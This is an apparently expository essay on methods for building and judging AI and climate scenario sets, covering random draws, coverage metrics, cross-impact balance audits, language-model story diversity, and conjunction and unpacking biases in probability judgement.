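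This comparison can't show that free-form writing works better. The second story was written with another year of evidence about language models. The drawn story came from two clicks, and two different clicks might have put language AI in the first period. Some of the worst errors also came from the writing, not the seed. The button gave Kokotajlo "automation of human labour", and he turned this into Tesla, 2021 and ten million jobs.

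Counting hits is also unfair to drawn stories, even when the probabilities behind them are perfect. Suppose a development really has a 20% chance. A writer who always leaves it out is right 80% of the time. A draw includes it 20% of the time, so the chance that the draw and the real outcome agree is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

On average, a random draw is less accurate than choosing the more likely outcome for every entry whose probability isn't exactly 0, 0.5 or 1. But it lets unlikely things happen in some of the stories, which may make the lost accuracy acceptable to a planner who wants to prepare for them. A draw is unsuitable for producing a single best guess.

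A fairer test would have several people write both kinds of story in the same month, from many random draws, and have one grader mark them all for difficulty as well as correctness. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, which grades the 2021 story, rates difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend behind it. With a scale like this, a strange draw that came true would earn credit for being hard to predict.

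### What happens when a writer redoes a silly draw

Independent draws sometimes produce nonsense. Kokotajlo's list includes both rapid progress and stagnation in hardware, and the button can draw both at once. He called this a major limitation and suggested that users redo any future that seems silly, but doing so changes the probabilities.

The four-factor example shows by how much. Suppose a planner gives automated research a probability of 0.6, a clear front-runner 0.3, escalating rivalry 0.5, and open-weight models that match the frontier 0.4. She also accepts the two exclusions from the morphological analysis, which rule out rivalry without automated research, and a front-runner alongside open models that match the frontier. The chance of drawing the first contradiction is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the chance of the second is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A draw contains both with probability 0.20 ×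 0.12 = 0.024, so the share of contradictory draws is

0.20 + 0.12 − 0.024 = 0.296

or 29.6%. If she throws these away and clicks again, she removes half of the futures without automation and a smaller share of those with it. Taking the first exclusion alone, 0.6 of the probability has automation and 0.2 of the original 0.4 without it survives. Automation therefore rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. Rivalry survives only where research is automated, so it falls to 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%. The second exclusion involves the other two factors and doesn't affect these figures.

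She has learned nothing new about AI or diplomacy, yet her stories now contain more automation and less rivalry than she expected. If she set her probabilities without thinking about how the factors were linked, and then discovered the contradiction, 75% would be a reasonable revision. If her 60% already took those links into account, redoing draws has distorted her view.

Kokotajlo also suggested flipping a coin to choose between two contradictory results, which shifts the numbers in the same direction, but by less. One could also draw from the nine configurations that passed the morphological screening, with equal chances. That avoids contradictions but ignores her probabilities.

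| State | What she entered | Redo contradictory draws | Flip a coin | Equal draw from the nine | Conditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | 60% | 75% | 70% | 67% | 60% |
| Escalating rivalry | 50% | 37.5% | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| Clear front-runner | 30% | 20.5% | 24% | 33% | 30% |
| Open models match | 40% | 31.8% | 34% | 33% | 40% |

The last column shows the remedy that keeps her beliefs. She draws research first, with a 60% chance of automation. Rivalry has no chance without automation, so it needs a chance of 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%, with automation to come out at 50% overall. Likewise, she draws the race before the open models, which have no chance if there is a front-runner and a chance of 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%, if the race is close. Working out these figures can also reveal inconsistent probabilities. Had she put rivalry at 70% and automation at 60%, rivalry would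 have needed a conditional chance above 100%, because her exclusion implies that rivalry can't be likelier than automation.

Screened configurations work equally well if each of the nine has its own weight. Nine weights are manageable, but weighting the 210 configurations left by the Centre for Future Generations' published rules would take a long afternoon, and most of the weights would be guesses.

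Drawing in time order, as Kokotajlo did, is a third remedy. Suppose the 60% for automation covers the four years to 2030 and she draws in two-year steps. If the chance is the same in each step, it must be

1 − √0.4 ≈ 0.37

per step. If automation comes up in the first step, she raises the chance of rivalry for the second. Kokotajlo thought that this version mostly avoids the trouble with correlations. Developments within a single step remain independent, however, so contradictions can still turn up there. Shorter steps reduce them, at the cost of more than forty fresh probabilities each time.

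Redrawing does the most damage when the writer has a low tolerance for strangeness. Suppose she also redoes every draw that combines automated research with a binding agreement, because it looks odd to her. She now discards 56% of her draws. Automation is back at 60%, but so is rivalry, and neither now appears without the other. She can no longer draw automated research under a treaty, a future she might badly need to think about. CIB also rejects that combination, as one that needs outside support, but it does so with explicit scores that others can dispute. A writer who redraws until she likes the result leaves no record of what she rejected unless she saves every draw and the reason for each rejection.

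### Dice, cards and flowcharts

In tabletop exercises, where participants play governments and companies, chance is usually applied to one event at a time. If a player orders the sabotage of a rival's data centre and the referee puts the odds of success at 30%, a ten-sided die can settle it, with 1 to 3 counting as a success. The roll prevents the most persuasive player from getting a preferred outcome through argument. The referee still sets the odds, so her views shape the story as much as the probabilities set for a random-draw button would.

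Card decks supply stranger combinations. In "The Thing from the Future", a game by Stuart Candy and Jeff Watson, players draw cards that specify a kind of future, a setting, a type of object and a mood, then describe an object from that world. Every card in a shuffled deck is equally likely to be drawn, so the draws can prompt stories but don't reflect anyone's view of what will happen and can't be used to test a probability. A group could build a deck that reflects its own view by including three copies of a likely development for each copy of an unlikely one.

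Flowcharts handle the links between factors better than the button, because the user sets each probability on the assumption that she has already reached that point. In some, the user sets these conditional probabilities with sliders, and the program multiplies them along every path to give the total chance of each ending. A user could also roll a die at each question and write up the resulting path. The *Singularity Possibilities Map* doesn't use chance. A user answers about 20 questions on AI capability, alignment, governance and power, and arrives at one of 28 scenarios with a narrative timeline. She can see what her beliefs imply, but the same answers always lead to the same scenario.

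Seeds are also useful with language models, which tend to produce similar stories when many people make the same request. Asking the model to "choose at random" isn't a good solution, because models, like people, pick some options more often than others. It is safer to make the draw in an ordinary program and give the model the result, much as the simulated German energy panel left its random shocks to a separate program. Someone should then check that the finished story keeps every drawn state. If a seed combines automated research with a binding treaty, the model may write the treaty so loosely that it restricts nothing, and the unusual combination that made the seed useful is lost.

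Kokotajlo found the button fun and "perhaps even slightly useful", but he was judging from his own use, and testing whether seeds make stories more original would take an experiment. A good experiment could compare three groups of writers, given random seeds, seeds chosen by a person, or no seeds. The group with chosen seeds is needed because any prompt might help a writer get started. If that group did as well as the one with random seeds, the benefit would come from having a prompt, not from the randomness.

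### Using draws to check one's own probabilities

Kokotajlo also used the button to check his probabilities. The futures it generated seemed too crazy to him, so he decided that the probabilities were too high across the board.

It is easy to set probabilities too high on a long list. A 20% chance feels cautious for a single plausible development, but forty developments at 20% each imply that, on average, eight will happen before AGI. Correlations between developments affect which ones occur together and how much the total varies from draw to draw, but they don't change the average. So a user who thinks eight is too many has good reason to lower her figures, even though the button ignores correlations.

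Her reason is weaker if the number of events seems right but their combination looks absurd. The problem may then be that the events were drawn independently, and lowering every probability would be the wrong correction. Counting the events in about twenty draws before reading them as stories helps to show whether the problem is the number of events or their combination.

A scenario can seem too crazy and still come true. Someone in 2019 who drew a pandemic, a major land war in Europe and chatbots with billions of users, all within seven years, might well have lowered her probabilities. Direct estimates can also differ widely from calculated ones, and the gap doesn't show which is wrong. One person who filled in a flowchart of AI futures got a 1.1% chance of a good outcome, but his direct estimate for utopia was 88%. He suspected that the chart lacked some important paths and planned to look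 for where it differed from his view of the world.

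## What scenario sets leave out and whether they are consistent

The man whose flowchart gave him a 1.1% chance of a good outcome suspected missing paths only because the figure clashed with his own estimate. People often don't notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of reasons why a car won't start. Six branches named specific causes, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh covered all other problems. Participants estimated the share of starting failures that belonged under each branch. Those who saw the whole diagram put about 8% under "all other problems".

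A second group saw the diagram without three of its named branches, to which the first group had assigned about 39% of failures. If the second group had noticed the gap, they would have put about 47% of failures under "all other problems", but they put 14% there. Professional mechanics also overlooked much of what was missing.

In *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, Hirt and Castellan (1988) proposed that people reassign a missing cause to one of the remaining branches, for example by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. If so, the participants hadn't forgotten ignition faults, but their answers still didn't show that the diagram was incomplete. Most published scenario sets don't even have a branch for everything else.

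### Counting pairs of states

A planner can measure coverage by counting pairs of states:

pair coverage = pairs that appear in at least one scenario / pairs that the factors allow

The Centre for Future Generations' nine yes-or-no factors allow 144 pairs of states. One story settles every factor once, so it shows 36 of them, or 25%. A second story with every answer reversed brings the total to 72. Six stories can show all 144 if the writer chooses them like this:

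| Factor | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 | Story 5 | Story 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful AI agents | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Automated AI research | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Guardrails against misuse | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scalable alignment method | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Narrow American lead | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Clear front-runner | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
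| Powerful open-weight models | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Escalating rivalry | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Multilateral agreement | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

Story 1 has a "no" for every factor, so it supplies every no–no pair. Each factor has a "yes" in three of the other five stories, and no two factors have the same three. Any two groups of three out of five stories must overlap, so every two factors share a "yes" in some story. Because the groups differ, each factor also has a "yes" somewhere that the other has a "no". Software testers call this kind of table a covering array and use it to try every pair of settings in a few runs.

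The Centre's published rules forbid three of the 144 pairs. Covering the other 141 without breaking any rule takes seven stories. The Centre wrote ten endings, so it could have covered every permitted pair.

A set of stories that covers every pair of states can still miss combinations of three. In *AI 2027*, the effect of a US–China deal on humanity depends on whether automated researchers share human goals, so the deal, the researchers' goals and the outcome for humanity have to be considered together. Nine yes-or-no factors allow 672 combinations of three states. Six stories can show at most 504 of them, and covering them all takes twelve.

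### How different the scenarios are

Another approach is to measure how much the scenarios differ, most simply by counting the factors on which each pair differs. In *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios*, Tietje (2005) looks for a few consistent scenarios that differ from one another. In *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2016) treat choosing scenarios as an optimisation problem and search for the most diverse set.

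A set of stories can have a high average distance and still contain duplicates. Any two of the six stories in the table differ on five or six factors, and the average is 5.4, the highest possible for six stories. Three copies of story 1 and three copies of its exact opposite also average 5.4, but they cover only 72 pairs of factor values. The duplicates can be detected from the smallest distance between any two stories, which is zero in that set.

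Climate researchers have selected scenarios from a much larger set of possible combinations. While the field was designing a new generation of social and economic scenarios, one team asked experts which factors make emissions harder to cut or climate change harder to cope with. The team chose 13 factors from the 25 replies and gave each a low, medium and high trend, which allows 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations. Nineteen experts, each scoring only within their own field, then supplied the 1,404 scores for a cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis.

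The team ranked every combination by its worst inconsistency and kept the best 1,000. These scored between 0 (fully consistent) and 9, while the worst combinations scored 93 or more. The team then sorted the 1,000 into five types by how difficult it would be to cut emissions and to cope with the effects. All five types appeared, so the team could sketch a future for each. But in 850 of the combinations the two difficulties were both low, both medium or both high, so a planner who had picked a handful at random would probably have missed at least one of the mixed types. The boundaries between types also depended on the team's choices, since weighting the factors differently moved combinations from one type to another.

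### Factors that nobody listed

Pair coverage and distance both take the list of factors as given, so a set can reach 100% pair coverage on nine factors and still leave out a tenth. In *Integrating political economy and financial markets in qualitative scenario analysis*, Bohnet, Fliegel and colleagues reviewed the main climate scenario families and found that they mostly ignored climate movements, corporate lobbying and the expectations of financial markets, even though experts had worked on these scenarios for years. When they drew up their own list for the European Union, they asked four outside experts to criticise it, and two of the final 15 factors came from those experts.

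Events of 2025 provide a rough test of the AI lists. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable open-weight model. The Centre's nine factors include powerful open-weight models, but they don't include whether investors will keep paying for AI development. Neither do the five uncertainties that the British government used in 2023.

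Sometimes a list has the right factor but no state that fits what happened. In August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. This was neither escalating rivalry nor an agreement to restrict AI, and someone coding the year with yes-or-no factors would have to ignore it. *AI 2027* does not include such a deal either. In its scenario, China relies on smuggled, older and domestically made chips.

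The stories covered people's attachment to chatbots better than the grid did. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, which they blamed partly on ChatGPT, and lawmakers began to regulate companion chatbots. None of the Centre's nine factors covers emotional dependence on AI. *AI 2027* mentions that one American in ten considers an AI a close friend, and Kokotajlo's 2021 story also touched on the subject. Such a detail is easier to include in a story, where it takes only a sentence, because a grid needs a whole factor for it.

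These examples were chosen in hindsight, so they can't show how much the lists miss overall. In a fairer test, people who hadn't seen the framework would list the year's most important AI developments, and others would try to place each one in the grid. The share they couldn't place would estimate how much the lists miss. Planners could repeat this every year and use the developments that didn't fit to revise the factors.

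### Stories written by language models

Asking a language model for ten scenarios is an easy way to enlarge a set, but only if the ten differ from one another. Ross and Ross propose their simulated expert panel partly to widen the limited range of perspectives in ordinary scenario work. Research on other kinds of writing gives reason to check whether a model's scenarios do differ.

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had language models continue the same story openings many times and measured how often each plot element recurred. The models kept reusing the same combinations of plot elements, while elements from the human-written stories rarely reappeared. Switching to another company's model may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups,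 describing time as a river or as a weaver. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave models and people standard creativity tests, and the models' answers resembled one another more than the people's did.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that language models give more varied answers when a user asks for several at once, with a probability for each.

These experiments used short stories, metaphors and puzzles. Planning scenarios might turn out differently because the user can specify the states. A planner can check by asking a model for six AI scenarios, recording the state of each of the nine factors in each scenario, and counting the different pairs of states that appear. Six nearly identical scenarios would cover only a few more than 36 of the 144 pairs. Even covering all 144 would not reveal developments that both the model and the planner had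 overlooked.

### An audit of the UN climate panel's storylines

The best-known consistency check on an influential scenario set was done on the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. The report had four storylines: A1 is a world of rapid growth, A2 a divided world of self-reliant regions, B1 a converging world that moves to cleaner technology, and B2 a world of local solutions. A1 has three variants, in which energy is mostly fossil, mostly non-fossil or balanced. The panel presented the storylines as equally sound, and climate researchers used them for years.

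Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, reconstructed the storylines' assumptions about how each factor affects the others. They put these into a cross-impact balance (CIB) matrix and tested both the published scenarios and the combinations the panel hadn't used. The published scenarios varied widely in consistency, and the set left out several fully consistent combinations.

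Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* gives more detail from the doctoral work behind the audit. Some scenarios were self-reinforcing and could describe a long-term trend, while others were unstable and better suited to describing a transition. Very carbon-intensive futures, some with emissions possibly above any in the panel's report, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she altered the judgements. The non-fossil version of A1, which had the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, became much more consistent when she strengthened the influence of global environmental policy. The panel's scenarios weren't supposed to include new climate policies, but this one may have implicitly depended on them. She recommended making such policies an explicit factor.

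The set's shortage of carbon-intensive futures has a partly political history. The report originally had two fossil-heavy versions of A1, one based on coal and one on unconventional oil and gas. The IPCC says it combined them into a single group while governments were approving the summary for policymakers. Fischhoff and colleagues had found that splitting a branch of their diagram in two made people consider it more important. Merging two scenarios might make readers consider them less important.

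Schweizer and Kriegler chose the scores themselves, and another team reading the same storylines might have chosen differently. Their findings about individual storylines are less reliable than their result for carbon-intensive futures, which held when the scores were changed. Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, thought the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios, but warned that the worldviews of the people who fill in the table influence the results and that the formal procedure can hide this.

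### Checks on energy scenarios

Energy researchers have raised the same concern. Song, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency*, argue that energy models often combine assumptions developed separately by different specialists. A model might assume that heat pumps and electric cars spread quickly without the grid expansion they need, and still produce totals that add up. They propose screening the assumptions with CIB first. They don't score any existing scenarios, so the paper leaves open how common such contradictions are.

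A simpler check compares scenarios with historical records. The IAM Consortium, a network of climate modelling groups, flags any scenario whose global energy use for 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2025 differs by more than 20% from the recorded figure. This check, called *Historical Vetting*, can identify a scenario that starts from the wrong figures, which a CIB matrix wouldn't reveal. An AI scenario could likewise be internally consistent but start from the wrong level of computing power.

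Bohnet and colleagues used CIB to build new scenarios instead of auditing old ones, and their results show that the set-up can determine which scenarios count as consistent. Twenty-one experts scored the influences among the 15 factors, each of which had two possible states in 2035. The researchers asked for one of the four scores for each influence and filled in the other three by reversing signs, as in the four-factor example. Of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 configurations, two were consistent. In one, warming is limited to 1.5°C, carbon prices are high and stable, and inequality falls. In the other, warming exceeds 3°C and policy is fragmented.

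The reversed signs make the two scenarios exact opposites, so the second follows from the first. The researchers left out middle states, such as 2°C of warming, because they expected respondents to tend to choose them. This gave clearer answers, but a reader who sees only two consistent futures could easily conclude that a moderate one is unstable, which the study did not test.

### Whether outsiders can follow the reasoning

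A consistent scenario can still give readers no way to check it. *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios* (Kosow, 2015) tested this on two projects that fed CIB scenarios into computer models. One produced background assumptions to 2030 for the German environment agency's models, and the other explored Lima's water supply up to 2040. Kosow interviewed 32 people, including modellers, scenario specialists and outside stakeholders, and compared successive versions of the scenarios.

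She distinguished four things a user might want to trace: which developments the team considered, how it thought they influenced one another, how it put each scenario together, and why it chose that particular set. People in both projects could easily trace the first. The other three were hard to follow for anyone who wasn't a method expert or hadn't taken part in that step. The matrix recorded the influences, but readers could no longer see them once the team had turned the scenarios into stories and numbers. Even modellers inside the projects had trouble, because they hadn't taken part in some of the CIB work.

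Consistency also weakened as scenarios were converted from one form to another. In Lima, the team abandoned the CIB structure of one of its four scenarios to keep the support of the group that had helped create the scenarios. The stories broadly matched the water model's numbers, but the matrix and the water model represented the system differently, and the team compared the two only selectively.

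AI scenario sets have the same weakness. The Centre for Future Generations' factors are easy to find, but one of its published rules contradicts its stories. Kosow's result suggests that publishing a matrix wouldn't be enough. Each story would also have to state which influences make it consistent, perhaps in a note beside the relevant event.

### What practitioners report

Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, collected comments on CIB from 13 reports and sorted them into seven promises and seven challenges. Many of the comparisons are with intuitive logics, the usual method, in which a group discusses the trends and then writes stories. The lead author invented CIB, so the reviewers had some interest in a favourable result, but they report the complaints at length.

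Users most often expected CIB to produce better stories, because a computer can check every combination of factors and experts do not have to judge whole futures in their heads. They also expected wider coverage. In three case studies that compared CIB with group discussion, CIB turned up futures the groups had missed. In a study of the steel industry, CIB instead helped by narrowing the range of futures, because freely combining the factors would have led to misleading conclusions. Another expected benefit was openness, which some users hoped would also limit wishful thinking.

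Users also had complaints, most obviously about the time the work takes. To keep it manageable, teams usually use only 10 to 20 factors, so they leave out influences that matter somewhat and spend long meetings arguing about which to drop. Some participants resisted the procedure, and in one project, one group of experts took to it easily while another was reluctant. Several reports recommend using other methods to choose the factors and to pick a few scenarios when many pass the test.

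The reviewers conclude that CIB suits projects that need consistency, a clear record or broad coverage, while group discussion suits projects that have little time or are meant to express people's hopes. They say they can't tell how much publication bias has shaped the results. A team whose matrix produced nothing useful after months of work has little reason to write it up, so CIB probably takes more time and effort than the published reports suggest.

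### How much consistency is worth

Experts' scores reflect their beliefs, and a group's final score may come from a majority vote or from whoever has the most authority in the room. Defenders of CIB reply that storytellers have beliefs too, and that a critic can at least find and change a number in a matrix. The second point holds only if outsiders can read the matrix, and Kosow's interviews suggest that most can't. The study that screened 1.5 million climate combinations used two expert panels, which kept the experts' disagreements visible. Both panels found that the quality of governance separated the futures where people could cope with climate change from those where they couldn't. They disagreed about the role of innovation, so a reader can put more trust in the finding about governance.

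History also passes through states that CIB rejects. In the four-factor example, 2025 was roughly a combination of research that still needs people, escalating rivalry, a close race and open-weight models a little behind the frontier. With the illustrative scores, this configuration fails on all four factors. The general morphological analysis had also removed it, through the rule against rivalry without automation. A planner in 2020 who kept only the configurations that passed would therefore have excluded the one that roughly describes 2025.

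Kosow reports a similar criticism from researchers who study large social transitions, who say that inconsistencies are signs of change and deserve attention. Some CIB users agree. Ross and colleagues treat consistent scenarios as resting points and say that finding them doesn't show how a system responds to a shock. The 2020 review describes a compromise in which participants write down the futures they want without regard to consistency, then use the matrix to find what stands in the way.

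Filtering also reduces coverage. The four consistent configurations in the example include 20 of the 24 pairs of states. The morphological analysis had already ruled out two of the missing four, and only CIB excludes the other two. One of those two, a close race with lagging open-weight models, roughly matches the situation in 2025. A planner could restore both by adding a single rejected configuration, labelled as unstable.

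A scenario that passes the consistency test may still be improbable, as Song and colleagues note, and the climate audit supports their point. In 2010 Schweizer observed that global emissions were tracking the highest rates the panel had considered, which made the consistent carbon-intensive scenarios look like accurate forecasts. But Hausfather and Peters (2020) argued in *The 'business as usual' story is misleading* that the highest-emission pathway then in use had become increasingly implausible, because clean energy had got cheaper and coal use had grown less than expected. The consistency scores had measured how well high growth and heavy coal use support each other, not whether the world would choose them.

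The three comparisons in the review are too few to establish that CIB covers more than discussion does, and the reviewers ask for more studies that apply both to the same topic. AI would be a good subject because both kinds of material already exist. Organisers could randomly assign experts to write stories or fill in a matrix, giving both groups the same briefing and number of hours. A third group would have to write the list of factors used to measure coverage, since a list from the matrix group would favour its own scenarios. A year later, the organisers could check which set of scenarios had anticipated more of that year's events, including events missing from the list.

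## Conjunction and anchoring effects on probability judgements

A consistent scenario can still be improbable, so planners have to judge how likely it is. Psychologists have studied two ways that reading a scenario can distort this judgement. The conjunction effect is the tendency to judge a detailed combination of events more probable than one of its parts. Anchoring is the tendency of later judgements to stay close to a starting number or example.

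### What each added detail costs

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Every future in which both happen is also a future in which A happens, so the combination can't be the more probable of the two. Over a long story the loss is large. If a story has nine steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13

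A reader who finds each step convincing may finish the story thinking it is likely, although there is an 87% chance that something in it goes differently.

### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether professionals make this mistake. They ran the experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 and published it in 1983. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the probability that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

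The geometric mean, which suits answers that range from under 0.01% to over 50%, was 0.14% in the group that judged the suspension alone and 0.47% in the group that judged the invasion and the suspension together. The more detailed event was therefore rated more than three times as likely as the simpler one. A second pair of questions showed a smaller effect. Forecasters put the probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller because a fall in oil consumption makes people think of high prices anyway.

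No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. One could argue that the question gave the second group a useful idea. Poland was under martial law at the time, and the first group may not have considered that an invasion could lead to a diplomatic break. On that view, 0.14% was too low. The experiment can't settle which group was closer to the truth, but the two averages can't both be right, and the groups differed only in whether they had read about a cause.

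Other experiments in the paper showed how much a causal link between events affects people's judgements. When the researchers asked students whether a man in a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, 58% chose the second. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% chose the combination. The numbers were the same, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

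Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. Those whose list included "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked it higher than other students ranked "killed one of his employees", though he might have killed the employee for many other reasons. From several problems like this one, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive tends to raise the judged probability when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't come to mind at once. A skilled scenario writer looks for such motives. "An AI company hides a worrying test result because its rival is a month behind" is easier to believe than "an AI company hides a worrying test result", even though it is less probable.

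Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned that relying on them to estimate probabilities can be "highly misleading". Their second reason, besides the conjunction effect, was that scenarios suit outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, but not equally probable outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. The automation of AI research on schedule can be told as a chain of likely steps, but a delay might come from a war, a chip shortage, a loss of investors' confidence or an unforeseen technical problem, and no single story about a delay would seem very likely.

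### Counting futures instead of judging them

Some psychologists argued that the mistake comes largely from asking for the probability of a single event. The debate centred on Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, which describes Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. But when Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer asked people how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, the effect disappeared.

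Kahneman replied that the effect had disappeared because each participant had estimated both numbers and could see that one group contained the other. When different people estimated each number, the effect returned. Hertwig then objected to the word "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, some guests may be only one or the other. Participants might have taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group.

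The two sides agreed to settle the matter together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which each student estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. The experiments differed in how many other descriptions ("fillers", such as high school teachers) each student judged.

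| Description | One filler | No filler | Five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Hertwig's clearer wordings removed the effect when there were no fillers, as he had predicted, but not when there were fillers. Kahneman suspected that people analyse a description when they see it alone, but judge it by how well it fits the person when they have to compare it with others. Results for a second character, James, were less regular, with no effect in the first experiment. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed at the end.

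Twenty years later, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the joint study with 1,032 people. They found the effect for Linda but not for James, and found no support for the idea that the word "and" caused it. FORRT's catalogue of replications therefore classes the result as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

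Readers of a published set of scenarios are much like the students with fillers, because they see the stories side by side and will naturally compare them. If Kahneman was right about comparison, asking them of each story "In how many of 100 futures would this happen?" won't remove the effect.

Counting helps far more when the same person estimates both the conjunction and its parts. In another health survey problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. 65% gave the second a higher figure. This error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25% when the questions were about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes.

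A planner can apply the same procedure to the four-factor example by imagining 100 futures for 2030, using the probabilities from the section on random draws. AI systems do nearly all AI research in 60 of them. Rivalry between the United States and China escalates in 50 of those 60. The race at the frontier is close in 35 of those 50, and open-weight models match the frontier in 20 of those 35. This combination is the most probable of the nine configurations she allows (the next has 16 futures), but she should still expect a different one in 80 of the 100.

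### Unpacking, and what it did to political experts

Describing an event in more detail can also raise its judged probability even when the details don't change the event. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" covers the same deaths as "death from a natural cause", but people give it a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking.

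The researchers had participants take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates across digits added up to more than 100%. The digits were obviously arbitrary, to rule out the possibility that people treat a category as important because the researcher has chosen to mention it.

Unpacking the alternatives to an event, by contrast, lowers its judged probability. A planner who has just read four ways AI could cause a catastrophe will probably judge catastrophe more likely than one who has just read four ways companies and governments could prevent it.

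Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts, had experts work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and about Japan's economy, much as scenario consultants do with their clients. According to Econlib's (2006) review of his book, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

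The exercise asked experts to imagine Quebec seceding and the rest of Canada then breaking up, with the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario while Alberta moved towards the United States. The experts judged the probability of each path separately and lost sight of the others. They also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, which made their forecasts less accurate. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts Tetlock calls "foxes" when they specialised in the country in question. He had found that foxes were generally better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who view the world through one big theory, but the hedgehogs avoided this error by dismissing the strange scenarios.

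Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, so an outcome at 40% would drop to about 25%. But the outcomes with the most vivid stories would still have too large a share.

In both of Tetlock's topics, the changes people imagined didn't happen, so the result may not carry over to AI. Todd found that most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, so an exercise that raised their estimates of rapid change might have made them more accurate. But an exercise that raises every probability doesn't help an expert judge which ones should be higher. If she gives a plateau, steady progress and a take-off 60% each, the exercise hasn't helped her decide which to prepare for.

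### How improbable is an AI story?

The conjunction rule makes an easy weapon against any detailed scenario. Gary Marcus used it on *AI 2027*. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, a newsletter essay, reports his calculation. He identified eight conditions that the story needs and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. The result is

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.000000000039

or 0.0000000039%, which he called "indistinguishable from zero".

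This is right only if each condition still has a 5% chance after the earlier ones have been met. The conditions of an AI story usually depend on each other. If AI systems are already doing nearly all AI research, very fast progress is much less surprising than it would be today. Suppose the first condition has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones are met. The probability of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.04%, which is ten million times higher than 0.05⁸.

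Any sufficiently detailed account of a year would have looked very improbable in advance, including an account of what actually happened, so a detailed story should be compared with others told in equal detail. If each step in the nine-step story has an 80% chance regardless of the others, the whole story has a 13% chance. Each version in which exactly one step fails has a chance of 0.8⁸ × 0.2, or about 3.4%. The original is four times as likely as any of these, and no equally detailed story about those nine steps is more probable.

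The story can also stand for a family of similar futures. The chance that at least eight of the nine steps happen is

0.134 + 9 × 0.0336 ≈ 0.44

so a planner who prepares for roughly this future is preparing for something with a 44% chance. Real stories are less forgiving, since the failure of an early step often prevents the later ones.

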